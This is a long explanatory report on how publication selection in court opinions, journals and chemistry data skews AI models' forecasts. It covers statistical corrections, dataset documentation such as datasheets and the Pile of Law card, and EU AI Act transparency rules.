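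Memorised results cannot explain GPT-4's success on the unpublished studies, so the model must have learned something general about how Americans respond to survey questions. Most of that knowledge may come from ordinary writing by and about people, which journals do not filter.

However, correlation does not measure whether effects are overestimated, which is the error that selection is most likely to cause. A forecaster who doubled every effect would still have a perfect correlation with the truth. GPT-4 did overestimate the effects, by a factor of about two according to Bickley, an economist who reviewed the work. Its ranking of the effects may still be useful, but a researcher who relied on its estimates to plan an experiment would recruit too few people. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so an effect half as large requires four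 times as many.

Publication bias could produce some of this exaggeration. Small studies often miss a real effect, and if those results disappear, the ones that remain are the lucky overestimates. Bao and colleagues give a formula for the average visible result:

θ + σ × sφ(z − c) / (1 − sΦ(c − z))

Here θ is the true effect, σ is a study's standard error and z is θ/σ. A result counts as null if it is below c standard errors, and s is the share of null results that disappear. The symbols φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the normal curve. In the TESS studies, null results were published a third as often as strong ones, which suggests s = 2/3. With that value and the usual one-sided threshold of c = 1.645, an effect of one standard error looks 43% too large, an effect of two looks 16% too large and an effect of three looks 4% too large.

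The average would double only if the true effect were tiny, about a quarter of a standard error, so selection of this strength is unlikely to explain the whole error. GPT-4's simulated people may also respond to a message more readily than real people, who skim it or are distracted.

Other tests show a similar mixture of success and failure:

- Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science*, study, found a correlation of 0.89 between GPT-4's forecasts and the actual effects in one large experiment. The figure for 119 human experts was 0.87.
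- *The AI interviewer* describes a study by Cui and colleagues that used GPT-4 to simulate 154 psychology experiments. It reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another.
- Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) predicted the conclusions of field experiments. Their system was almost always right about 71% of the conclusions and almost always wrong about 18%.

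The last result shows that a model can be right most of the time overall and still be wrong every time about a particular kind of experiment. Running the model again will not reveal the mistake.

These findings are compatible with the shortage of null hypotheses, because Bao and colleagues asked models what to study, while Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 how people would respond. A model might forecast a negligible effect fairly accurately and still never suggest studying it. For someone choosing between experiments, asking the model to forecast the result of each one may be safer than asking which idea is best.

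### Reviewer models and rejected papers

Reviews of conference papers look like a good remedy for models that learn to judge only from successes. Some conferences post their reviews on a website called OpenReview, and a few, including the machine learning conference ICLR, also post the submissions they rejected. A model trained on these would have examples of both outcomes, unlike the models of Gong and colleagues, which were trained only on papers that journals had accepted.

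Collecting every rejected manuscript would recover few of the missing null results. In the TESS data, researchers had written up only about 13 of every 80 unpublished null results. The collection would still lack the other 67, because nobody submitted them.

The labels are also ambiguous. Lee distinguishes papers that reviewers reject for flawed methods from those they reject because a sound experiment found nothing. A model that learns only "accept" or "reject" cannot tell these apart, and might come to treat a null result as a flaw. The review text could help, since reviewers usually give reasons. But reviewers agree on only 61% of pairs, so many of the decisions would be close to chance, and a model could not learn to predict them reliably even with more examples.

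There is little direct evidence on how such models treat null results. GraphEval, an earlier system for rating research ideas, sorts them into the categories that conferences use, from rejection to the most prominent kind of acceptance. Bao and colleagues found that it judged novelty at close to chance, but they had retrained it on their scientists' ratings, so the result is not evidence about training on real decisions. Lee proposes giving a model examples of failed studies to see whether its reviews catch more errors, but describes the idea as untested.

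Researchers could test a reviewer model for bias against null results by writing two versions of the same paper, one reporting a positive result and the other a null result. Both versions would have identical methods and a sample large enough to detect a worthwhile effect. A model that judged the quality of the research would score the methods equally. Researchers could then compare a model trained only on accepted papers with one trained on both accepted and rejected papers to see whether the rejections reduced the bias or made it worse.

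Reviews are also becoming a less independent source. Lee reports that Pangram Labs, a company that detects AI-written text, flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. A model trained on those reviews would learn partly from other models' judgments, including any tendency to avoid low scores.

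## Correcting for decisions the model never saw

Developers can correct a model for missing decisions only if they know something about those decisions. Some corrections require little more than the publication rate for each outcome, while others require the unpublished decisions themselves.

### Weighting the published cases

Inverse-probability weighting requires an estimate of how likely the court was to publish each case. The developer gives every published case a weight of one divided by that probability, so that it also represents similar unpublished cases. In the invented court with 1,000 similar appeals, judges published 42.9% of reversals and 10.0% of other decisions. A published reversal gets a weight of about 2.3, and any other published decision gets about 10. The 39 published reversals count as 91 and the 91 other published decisions count as 909, which brings the reversal rate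 back to 9.1%. During training, the developer multiplies each case's loss by its weight.

Official statistics can supply rough publication rates, but a low rate produces a large weight. Federal appeals courts published 2.1% of their decisions in appeals by people without lawyers, so the published decisions would have an average weight of about 48. One unusual opinion would then count in training as if about 47 unpublished decisions were just like it.

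Weighting can't correct for kinds of case that the court never publishes. Suppose staff lawyers handled 300 of the 1,000 appeals, and the court reversed in six of these and published none. All 130 published decisions then come from the other 700 appeals, in which the court reversed 85 times, or 12.1%. Weights based on publication rates among the 700 recover the 12.1% but leave out the 300 staff appeals. Weights based on rates for the whole court give the correct average of 9.1%, but the model then forecasts a 9.1% chance of reversal for a staff appeal, when the true chance is 2%. No weight can fix this, because each weight is one divided by the publication rate, which is zero for staff appeals.

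### Modelling the choice to publish

James Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979) deals with selection that depends on something nobody recorded. A standard example is wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have jobs. Heckman's approach uses two equations, one for the outcome and one for selection:

y = xβ + u

s = 1 if zγ + v > 0

Here x and z are recorded facts, β and γ measure how much those facts matter, and u and v stand for everything unrecorded. If u and v are correlated, the selected cases have unusual values of u. When both follow a bell curve, the average outcome among selected cases is

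E(y | x, s=1) = xβ + ρσ × φ(zγ)/Φ(zγ)

where ρ is the correlation between u and v, σ is the standard deviation of u, and φ and Φ again describe the normal curve. The researcher first estimates the selection equation from all the cases, then adds the ratio φ/Φ to the outcome equation as an extra variable. This keeps the effect of selection from distorting β.

Suppose y is the strength of an appeal and ρ is 0.5. If a court publishes 13% of one type of case, the published ones are on average 0.81 standard deviations stronger than their recorded facts suggest. If it publishes 60%, the difference is 0.32.

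Heckman's method needs the recorded facts of hidden cases but not their outcomes, and court dockets could often supply those facts. It also works much better with some fact that affects publication but not the result. Without one, the correction depends heavily on the assumed bell curve. In Grunwald's Third Circuit data, the panel's political makeup might be such a fact, since it was linked to publication but hardly to the rate of affirmance. However, if politically mixed panels hide the cases on which their judges disagree, they differ from other panels in which cases they publish as well as how many, and a single selection equation cannot capture that.

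*Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2019) estimates how the chance of publication depends on a study's result. One of its methods uses projects that repeat published studies and report whatever they find. Without selection, the original results and the repeats would differ only by chance, in both directions. If many originals fall just above the threshold for statistical significance and their repeats fall below it, journals were probably filtering on significance. For laboratory experiments in economics and psychology, Andrews and Kasy estimated that significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. The ratio in the TESS survey experiments was about three, so a correction estimated in one literature may not suit another.

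Once researchers know the publication probability p(x) for a result x, they can calculate how likely a true effect θ is to produce a published result of that size:

f(x | θ, published) = p(x) × f(x | θ) / E[p(X) | θ]

They can then find the values of θ that fit the published result. Cheng points out that such methods don't carry over to case law, because a ruling has no effect size or standard error. Courts also rarely have a second panel decide the same appeal afresh.

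### Counting what several databases missed

For court rulings, Cheng instead adapts a method ecologists use to count fish. A researcher catches ten fish, tags them and puts them back, then catches another ten. The more tagged fish in the second catch, the fewer other fish the pond probably holds.

Legal databases can take the place of the two catches. Here is an invented example with two databases of rulings on a type of expert witness:

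| | Exclusions | Admissions |
|---|---|---|
| In database A | 60 | 12 |
| In database B | 50 | 10 |
| In both | 30 | 3 |
| In at least one | 80 | 19 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 40 |

The estimated total is the count in A multiplied by the count in B, divided by the number in both. Admissions overlap less between A and B than exclusions do, which suggests that a larger share of admissions is missing. Correcting for this raises the admission rate from 19% to 29%.

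Cheng's full model uses six databases. It allows for some cases attracting more attention than others and some databases being more complete, and it accounts for the overlap between the big databases, which all include the officially published opinions. Cheng tested it on simulated sets of 250 cases with a true admission rate of 33%. Under strong publication bias, the admission rate among visible cases was 13.7%, and the correction raised it to 34.6%. Under moderate bias, the correction raised it from 24.4% to 31.1%. The simulated cases mostly followed the model's own assumptions, so these results show only that the calculation works when those assumptions hold.

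One assumption of the method is that every case could have appeared in some database. Cheng compares cases that violate it to fish that dislike the bait and so never get caught. The First Circuit judgments missing from all three commercial databases are an example, apparently because the companies relied on the same free court website. Databases with the same gap would overlap heavily, so the method's estimate of the number of missing cases would be too low.

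The databases must also have the same kind of bias. If a researcher added a list of admissions compiled by defence lawyers, many would appear in no other database, and the estimated number of hidden admissions would rise sharply. Someone could produce almost any estimate by choosing the length of such a list.

### Limits without assumptions

A developer can calculate limits on the overall reversal rate without assuming anything about the hidden cases. In the court with 1,000 appeals, 39 published decisions are reversals and the results of 870 appeals are unknown. If the court reversed in none of the 870, the overall rate is 3.9%. If it reversed in all of them, the rate is 90.9%. The developer cannot narrow this range using the published opinions alone.

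It is plausible that the court publishes reversals at least as readily as other decisions. If so, the true reversal rate cannot be above the published rate of 30%. A small sample of unpublished decisions can narrow the range further. Suppose a researcher draws 100 of the 870 at random and finds six reversals. The 95% confidence interval for the reversal rate among unpublished decisions is then about 2% to 13%, which puts the overall rate between about 6% and 15%.

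### Collecting the hidden cases

Sampling federal appeals this way can be inexpensive if the researcher wants only the results. At PACER's ten cents a page, 100 two-page rulings would cost $20, though the briefs would cost far more.

Some decisions, however, aren't on any list that researchers could practically sample from. Cheng explains that judges make most rulings on evidence aloud, and often the only record is a paper transcript that the court reporter sells. Few trials involve an expert on false confessions, for example, so a random sample of transcripts would contain hardly any rulings on such experts. A complete collection is more realistic for a single area of law, and Cheng gives the example of Lex Machina, a company that has tried to assemble every US intellectual property case.

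Medical trial registries list a trial near its start, before anyone knows the result, so a failed trial stays on record even if no journal publishes it. The sponsor may never post the result, but researchers can still count how many results are missing. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, propose a similar central register for hypotheses that AI systems generate.

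Patent offices keep unusually good records of rejected work. The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset, which Suzgun and colleagues released in 2022, contains more than 4.5 million US patent applications, including ones that never became patents. It includes the text as the inventor first submitted it, so a model can learn from what the examiner saw before deciding. The record still has gaps, because US applicants who don't seek patents abroad can ask the office not to publish an application unless it succeeds. A rejection is also less final than a court's decision, since applicants can amend their claims and try again.

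#### Private arbitration awards

Some organisations already own a large set of unpublished decisions. In arbitration, parties take their dispute to a private decision-maker, whose ruling, called an award, is usually confidential. The American Arbitration Association trained an AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 of its construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to its *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). The association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) reports that the system launched in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes without live witnesses.

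Both parties must agree to use the system. After they check its summary of their claims, it drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the award. The parties do not see the draft, according to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*.

Training on private awards avoids the publication filter but not earlier ones. Disputes that settled never led to an award, and the association's accounts do not explain how it chose the 1,500 awards. If it preferred awards with full reasons, the training data might have some of the same skew as published court opinions. In the association's early tests, disputes ended 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, but these figures don't measure whether the drafts are right. Since the awards are confidential, outsiders cannot easily check the training data.

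### Experiments with failed reactions

The clearest evidence on the effects of adding missing failures to training data comes from chemistry, because chemists can run thousands of reactions and record every result. Researchers can then deliberately hide or add failures.

Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, started with a model trained on 396,145 patented reactions to predict a reaction's product. They trained it further on one family of reactions in two ways. Ordinary fine-tuning used only successful reactions. The other method also used 748 failed reactions to train a second model, which learned to tell good predictions from bad ones and rewarded the first model accordingly. The table shows how often each version correctly predicted the product of a new successful reaction.

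| Successful reactions in training | Successes only | Successes and 748 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

Training on failures as well as successes helped when successes were scarce, but with ten times as many successes, fine-tuning on successes alone worked better. Toniato and colleagues created the failures for this experiment by moving an atom to the wrong position in a correct product. They also tried real laboratory results, where the gains were smaller. Validation accuracy rose from 61.0% to 64.4% with few successes and from 87.7% to 89.1% with all of them.

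All these scores count only successful reactions, so they do not show whether the model got better at predicting failure. That matters for comparisons with the courts, because a model trained on published opinions most needs to recognise appeals that will fail.

Strieth-Kalthoff, Sandfort and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning for Chemical Reactivity*, tested the harm from missing failures more directly. According to Bisht and colleagues, the team took systematically collected data and changed the mix of results to match the published literature. The correlation between predicted and actual results fell from 0.78 to 0.49, and the harm was greater for smaller training sets. Nobody appears to have run an equivalent experiment on court decisions.

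The same study found that a narrow choice of experiments also makes predictions worse. In one type of reaction, nearly 45,000 of 75,600 published examples used the same reagent, and reproducing that imbalance in the training data raised the prediction error by about 30%. A few thousand varied examples improved predictions substantially. This suggests that a modest sample of hidden cases may improve a model more than many more published ones.

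#### Inferring the failures

If nobody recorded the failures, a developer can try to infer them. In *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Boser, Spies and Glorius (2026) started with complete sets of reactions and hid all the known failures. Their method then had only known successes and reactions with unknown results.

The method moves some of the known successes into the pool as "spies". A classifier learns to tell the remaining successes from the pool and scores each reaction in the pool. Since the spies are known successes, their scores show how the other hidden successes are likely to score. The method labels a reaction as a failure only if it scores below nearly all the spies. In one dataset, 91% of the reactions it labelled as failures were failures, and it found 66% of the failures in the pool.

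Boser and colleagues then trained models to predict yield, the amount of product as a percentage of the theoretical maximum. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Dataset | Successes only | With inferred failures | All real results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,955 similar reactions | 11.1 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| 11,328 reactions chosen for variety | 27.9 | 12.3 | 7.05 |

The inferred failures closed 61% of the gap between the worst and best models in the smaller dataset and 75% in the larger one. In two other datasets they closed 47% and 33%.

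The theory behind the method assumes that the known successes are a random sample of all successes. In that case,

p(s=1 | x) = c × p(y=1 | x)

where s=1 marks a known success and c is the share of all successes that are known. In the court with 1,000 appeals, published reversals make up 3.9% of all appeals, and the court published 42.9% of its reversals. Dividing 3.9% by 0.429 gives the true reversal rate of 9.1%. The calculation uses none of the published affirmances, but it needs a list of all 1,000 appeals and a value for c.

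The main assumption probably fails in real courts, because a reversal that settles a new legal question is more likely to be published than one that corrects a routine mistake. Unpublished reversals might therefore look more like affirmances than like published reversals. The method would then label many of them as failed appeals and make the model underestimate the chance that an appeal succeeds.

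#### When a failure is only a mistake

Data on real failures can also mislead a model. *Yield Smarter, Not Harder*, a guide to machine learning for reactions, attributes some low yields in automated experiments to small errors in dispensing tiny volumes of liquid. Ryabukhin (2026) examined a dataset with many unsuccessful reactions and traced most of the models' prediction errors to technical problems or faults in the workflow. A model trained on such failures as if the chemistry were at fault learns that workable reactions are impossible.

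Labelling each failure with its cause would help. In addition to labels for flawed methods and sound null results, Lee proposes a third for studies where nobody can tell which it was. The legal equivalent might be to separate appeals that failed because of a missed deadline from those that a court rejected after considering the argument. Without that distinction, a model could learn to treat a good argument as weak when the appeal failed only because it was filed late.

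Careful data collection can avoid some of this noise. *Scaling High-Throughput Experimentation Unlocks Robust Reaction-Outcome Prediction* (2025) trained models on up to 100,000 systematically run reactions. In a contest to pick reactions that would work, 87.1% of the model's choices succeeded, compared with about 60.8% for chemists with PhD-level training. But private records are not always this useful. Bustillo and Rodrigues (2023), in *A focus on the use of real-world datasets for yield prediction*, discuss a model that did well on systematic experiments but surprisingly badly on a drug company's historical data.

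### Cheaper corrections when people use a model

A developer who cannot retrain a model can still correct its forecasts, most simply by stating the true base rate in the prompt. The radiology test by Fukushima and colleagues suggests that a model would adjust in the right direction, though perhaps not by the right amount.

Doing the arithmetic outside the model may be safer. Suppose a model trained on the 130 published decisions forecasts a 60% chance of reversal, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Dividing the odds by the publication ratio of 4.3 gives 0.35 to 1, or about 26%. The same division would overcorrect if the model had already learned from court statistics how rarely appeals succeed.

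The base rate must also fit the case. A chatbot that gave someone without a lawyer the national reversal rate or the Third Circuit's could still be far too optimistic, because neither rate is specific to people without lawyers.

Another option is to put hidden cases in the prompt. Lee proposes an experiment in which models forecast the results of clinical trials after seeing no other trials, related successes, related failures, both, or both with the causes of failure labelled. Lee expects successes alone to make the forecasts worse and labelled failures to help most. If that is right, a legal tool that retrieves only published opinions could make a model more optimistic whenever someone uses it.

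#### Declining to answer

A model could also withhold forecasts when its uncertainty is high, but *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* (2026) warns that standard measures of uncertainty cannot identify predictions that are unreliable because training examples are missing. One such measure trains several models and compares their predictions. If the models were trained on the same 130 published appeals, they would all predict a reversal rate of about 30%, and the measure would show low uncertainty even though the training data left out unpublished appeals.

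The warning is too broad, since some methods do flag cases that look unlike anything in the training data, but it is right about hidden cases that look just like published ones. For these, a developer could use outside knowledge to decide when to withhold a forecast, for instance for any type of appeal with a publication rate below 5%. But that would withhold forecasts from most people without lawyers, who have the fewest other sources of advice. Giving them the official success rate for similar appeals would be more useful than a refusal.

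#### Testing on a random sample

A random sample of all cases can show how large a correction the model needs. The test of 400 appeals described earlier would include about 56 reversals if the court reversed 14% of the time. That is enough to estimate a constant error in log-odds to within about 0.3, well below the error of 1.45 in the invented court. The sample is too small to estimate a separate correction for every type of appeal.

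A developer who cares most about people without lawyers could draw half the sample from their appeals. Weighting would then give a good estimate of the overall error, because the developer would know each case's exact chance of selection and every group would have some chance of being selected. The developer would need to update the sample regularly, since a court can change its publication habits or its reversal rate.

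### The costs of adding hidden cases

Hidden cases often contain private information, such as a prisoner's medical treatment or an immigrant's reasons for fearing a return home. Even when the case files are public, few people are likely to read them until a developer copies them into a dataset. Removing names helps, but an unusual set of facts can still identify someone. Companies also have reasons not to publish their failures, and Lee mentions intellectual property, competition and the extra work of writing up failed studies.

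Short rulings contain little legal reasoning, so a model trained to write like them might give users a result with no reasons. Developers can avoid this by using unpublished rulings to correct forecasts and published opinions to teach legal writing.

Routine decisions also contain common mistakes. A forecasting model should learn these mistakes, because a person deciding whether to appeal needs to know what the court will do. A model that drafts rulings should not learn them, but it could reproduce the habits of an overworked court if it learned from every decision equally. Weighting could make this worse by counting a mistaken affirmance ten times.

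## Documenting what a dataset leaves out

A developer who cannot obtain the hidden cases can still tell others that they are missing. The people who train a model on a dataset are often not the ones who assembled it, and they may know nothing about how a court or journal chose what to publish. In the electronics industry, each component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics and test results. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* that every dataset have one too.

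### Questions that would expose publication selection

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counts over fifty questions in a full datasheet. Many deal with funding, consent or privacy, but a few would expose publication selection if a developer answered them frankly. The table paraphrases four of these and gives possible answers for a dataset of published federal appeals opinions.

| Question | Frank answer |
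|---|---|
| Is the dataset complete or a sample, and what is the larger set? | It is a sample of all the appeals that the courts decided. |
| Is the sample representative, and how did you check? | No. Courts publish reversals about four times as readily as other decisions. |
| What was the sampling strategy? | We took everything available. Judges and court staff had already chosen what to publish. |
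| Which groups does the dataset identify, and how large is each? | Few of the appellants lacked a lawyer, although such appellants bring about half of all appeals. |

The answer to the first question largely determines the rest. A developer who defines the larger set as "all published opinions" can truthfully call the dataset complete, and readers will learn nothing about unpublished appeals from the other answers. Gebru and colleagues leave this definition to the dataset's creators. For a model that makes judgments, the larger set should be the cases people will bring to it.

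Another question in the datasheet is whether any information is missing from individual records, and why. Freilich describes an algorithm for child welfare decisions that considered whether parents were receiving mental health treatment. The government had this information only for parents whose treatment the state funded, so the algorithm was partly judging people by their income. Its developers might have noticed the problem if they had needed to explain why the information was missing for everyone else.

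In 2018, Bender and Friedman proposed a different document, the data statement, for language datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* describes its main requirements as the language variety and the speakers' demographics. Creators also explain why they chose the texts. In a dataset of court opinions, the speakers are the judges, so a data statement could show that women and Black judges wrote few of the opinions. It might leave out the fact that people without lawyers brought few of the appeals.

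### The Pile of Law's documentation

The Pile of Law, the large legal dataset described earlier, is better documented than many datasets. Its paper has long appendices, and it has a summary page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets and models. That page, *Dataset Card for Pile of Law*, has separate sections on biases and limitations. The biases section warns that the data "reflects the biases of governments and courts" and says that recent text is probably less overtly toxic. The limitations section is one sentence about the focus on American and English-language sources.

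The card's entries on bias and limitations don't mention unpublished opinions or decisions available only through PACER. The card describes the largest group of documents as US court opinions from CourtListener, up to the end of 2022. In the paper, Henderson and colleagues report that they included every opinion in CourtListener's collection. This is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean every opinion the courts wrote. Because both entries are filled in, an audit that looked only for blank fields would miss these omissions.

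There are clues elsewhere that the documents were selected. The card labels the immigration appeals "Precedential Decisions" and describes the documents from Securities and Exchange Commission proceedings as "significant." A table in an appendix on privacy rules cites a regulation that lets the Attorney General choose which immigration decisions to publish as precedents. A careful reader who found this table could work out that the immigration decisions are untypical.

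Henderson and colleagues were much more precise about their own choices. They explain that they removed posts containing profanity from Reddit's legal questions and answers, and kept only posts with at least one answer that had more than eight net upvotes. They took court filings only as far back as 2018 because CourtListener limits how fast anyone can download them. They left out judgments from the main free website for British and Irish cases because its terms forbid storing copies.

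They therefore documented the filters they applied or ran into themselves, but said little about the filters courts had applied earlier. This is understandable, since their paper is mainly about removing private and harmful material from training data. But a developer who relied on the documentation to build a forecasting model would not learn that the appeals in the dataset were a skewed sample.

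The format of the data makes the skew hard to measure. Each document comes with its text, a web address and two dates, but no separate fields for the result, whether the court published the opinion or whether the appellant had a lawyer. Users also can't rely on the creation dates to compare the number of opinions from each year with the courts' official totals. According to the card, the creation date for a CourtListener opinion is when someone uploaded it, not when the court issued it. Adding the decision date and those three fields would probably help users more than a longer warning about bias.

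### A medical comparison

The Pile, the general text collection mentioned earlier, contains court opinions and two large medical sources: PubMed Central, an archive of full journal articles, and a set of abstracts from the PubMed index. The research group EleutherAI created the Pile and wrote its datasheet. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) answers the question about funding separately for each source. For a collection of European Parliament debates, EleutherAI writes that it believes a school at the University of Edinburgh funded it but could not confirm this. Dataset creators could state their uncertainty about missing cases in the same way.

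The larger set is also hard to define for a medical dataset. A developer could include every article in PubMed and call the dataset complete, but it would still lack the 23 antidepressant trials that Turner and colleagues found only in the FDA's files.

Developers of medical models have an advantage over developers of legal ones, because some records of research exist before anyone knows the results. The Pile includes descriptions of projects that the US National Institutes of Health funded. Researchers write these before they do the work, so the descriptions include projects that later found nothing. A datasheet could report what share of those projects led to an article in PubMed. Users could then estimate how much research the articles leave out, though a low share would not prove publication bias, since some projects may be unfinished. The trial registries described earlier would allow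 a more exact count.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for what the summary must include and provides a form that companies must fill in before they place a model on the EU market. Companies first identify themselves and the model, and give the types of data and the overall size of the training data. They then describe their sources, including the large public datasets they used and the websites from which they copied the most text.

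The summary is meant to make training more transparent and help people enforce their rights, particularly copyright. A list of sources suits that purpose well, since a newspaper, for example, needs to know whether a company copied its articles. But someone who wants to know whether a model has learned from appeals like their own needs to know what the sources lack, and the form has no place for publication rates or missing outcomes.

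Suppose one company trains a model on every opinion in CourtListener, and another trains one on only the published opinions there. Both could name CourtListener as the source in their training data summaries, even though the second company's data would contain a much higher share of reversals. A specialist who knew how CourtListener collects opinions could infer from either summary that many First Circuit judgments were missing, but most readers without that knowledge could not.

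The Act's rules for high-risk systems are more relevant to selection. Article 10 calls on developers to use data that is sufficiently representative for the system's purpose and to identify relevant gaps. High-risk systems include tools that help judges research and apply the law. A general chatbot that answers a legal question from someone without a lawyer would usually fall outside this category, although that person is less likely than a judge to spot a mistake.

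### Proposals to change the record

Documentation would have less to explain if fewer decisions were missing. McAlister proposes that the federal appeals courts put every final decision by a judge on their free websites. The courts would have to do this themselves, because commercial database companies may have too little to gain from buying routine decisions through PACER. Each panel of judges would still choose the form of its decision.

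Releasing all of the judges' decisions would be a large improvement and would probably cost little, since the courts already store them electronically. In some years, the commercial databases have lacked as many as 40% of the decisions on the merits. But that release would still leave out the appeals that the clerk's office closes, which make up about a quarter of the total. Someone deciding whether to appeal needs to know about those too, because many failed when the appellant missed a procedural step.

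Freilich's proposals apply to legal information in general. Lawmakers and courts would consider how a rule affects the available data, and reweigh the harms and benefits of disclosure now that companies use legal records in bulk. Freilich gives the example of housing, where property sales are public records but leases usually are not, so researchers have good data on foreclosures and poor data on evictions. This gives tenants some privacy, but policymakers may overlook their problems.

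Courts could reasonably change how they label or release decisions to make the record more complete. Changing which court hears a dispute would be much harder to justify, because it would affect the parties directly and the benefit to future datasets is uncertain.

#### Null-result databases and corpus cards

For science, Chauhan proposes databases of null results that AI systems can search. Each entry would give the hypothesis, the method, the outcome, the effect size and its confidence interval, along with the entry's origin and a link to any plan the researchers registered in advance. A standard format would make failed experiments easier to find, and filling it in would take less time than writing a paper. This could help with the many null results that researchers never write up, but they would still need a reason to submit them.

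Chauhan also wants journals and conferences to require a "training corpus card" for papers that AI systems wrote or helped to write. The card would list the system's sources and its knowledge cutoff date. It would also state whether the developer had filtered out retracted papers, and whether the system's own reports could enter the collection it searches. The most relevant entry is "null-result coverage", the share of empirical claims in the collection that are negative, null or failed, which is 8% in Chauhan's example card.

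That percentage is less informative than it looks, because it counts only results already in the collection. Here are two invented fields in which researchers publish every positive result:

| | Studies | Null results | Null results published | Null-result coverage | Null results missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 1,000 | 80 | 80 | 8% | 0 |
| Field B | 1,000 | 500 | 43 | 8% | 457 |

The card would look the same for both fields, although field B has lost more than 90% of its null results. Chauhan acknowledges that the figure does not prove a collection is complete. Where registries exist, the card should also include the share of registered studies that have results in the collection, which would be 100% for field A and about 54% for field B.

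### Can documentation make a difference?

Documenting a dataset does not change the model trained on it. A model trained on the 130 published appeals from the invented court would forecast a 30% chance of reversal whether or not the dataset had a datasheet. Models can also fail to take account of warnings that are already public. Chauhan describes a study by Thelwall and colleagues (2025) in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 reports on the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other concerns. None of the reports mentioned the retractions or other concerns.

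People can use datasheets to choose a different dataset or correct a model's forecasts. Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read the datasheet questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans. A developer of a legal model who had to state what share of decisions in appeals without lawyers are published might decide to buy a sample of the unpublished ones. A datasheet doesn't help if nobody acts on it, and a regulator or customer could reduce that risk by also asking for test results on a random sample of cases.

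Developers also find it hard to describe cases they have never seen, and asking the supplier may not help. McAlister quotes an email from a Westlaw reference attorney who believed that Westlaw had every federal appeals decision, except perhaps a few that courts had sealed. A developer who trusted that answer would have described the data as complete.

Developers can often describe the missing decisions without reading them. The courts publish the number of appeals they decide, which is how McAlister discovered the gap, and publication rates by type of case are often known. Official statistics also give some results. In the year to September 2017, for instance, the appeals courts reversed in fewer than 5% of appeals in a category that includes state prisoners. The courts count a decision that reverses only part of a ruling as an affirmance, so the figure needs a note saying that it excludes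 partial reversals. Even so, a developer would learn far more about those prisoners' chances from this figure than from the few published opinions in their cases.

Some gaps would remain. Official statistics cannot show which judges agreed not to publish a decision in return for a colleague dropping a dissent. A datasheet also does not prove what a dataset contains, as Gebru and colleagues point out, so readers have to trust the datasheet's authors on anything they cannot check.

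The work involved is another obstacle. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* provides full datasheets for three popular datasets, but concludes that this is not feasible for a large number with limited resources, and uses much shorter "data briefs" for the rest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is stricter, recommending that no training dataset enter an organisation's registry without a datasheet. For a general language model with thousands of sources, a short document for each major collection of decisions would be a realistic compromise.

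### An example for federal appeals

Suppose a developer downloads every Lexis entry for decisions by the twelve regional federal appeals courts in the year ending September 2017. The document below uses McAlister's counts for that year and Brown and colleagues' figures for 2008 to 2018.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which cases should the dataset represent? | The 34,045 appeals that the courts decided on the merits. This excludes appeals that settled or ended on procedural grounds. |
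| What does it contain? | 24,826 entries, including some duplicates and procedural orders. |
| How many decisions are missing? | At least 9,219, or 27%. |
| Who decided what to include? | Judges and court staff chose which decisions to publish as precedent. Courts chose which to post online for free. Lexis did not routinely buy the rest. |
| How often do courts publish each type of decision? | Appellant without a lawyer, 2.1%; immigration, 6.3%; all civil appeals, 17.4%; environmental, 59.3%. |
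| How do the results differ? | Full or partial reversals make up 36–40% of published decisions, 9% of unpublished ones and 13–14% of all decisions. |
| What do we know about the missing decisions? | In one year of First Circuit cases, about 90% of them affirmed the ruling below, and nearly half involved appellants without lawyers. We do not know whether other circuits are similar. |
| Which facts does each entry record separately? | The date, the result, the type of case, whether the court published the decision and whether the appellant had a lawyer. |
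| What is the dataset suitable for? | Finding precedents and studying legal reasoning. |
| What is it unsuitable for? | Forecasting an appeal's chance of success without a correction for missing decisions, especially for someone without a lawyer. |
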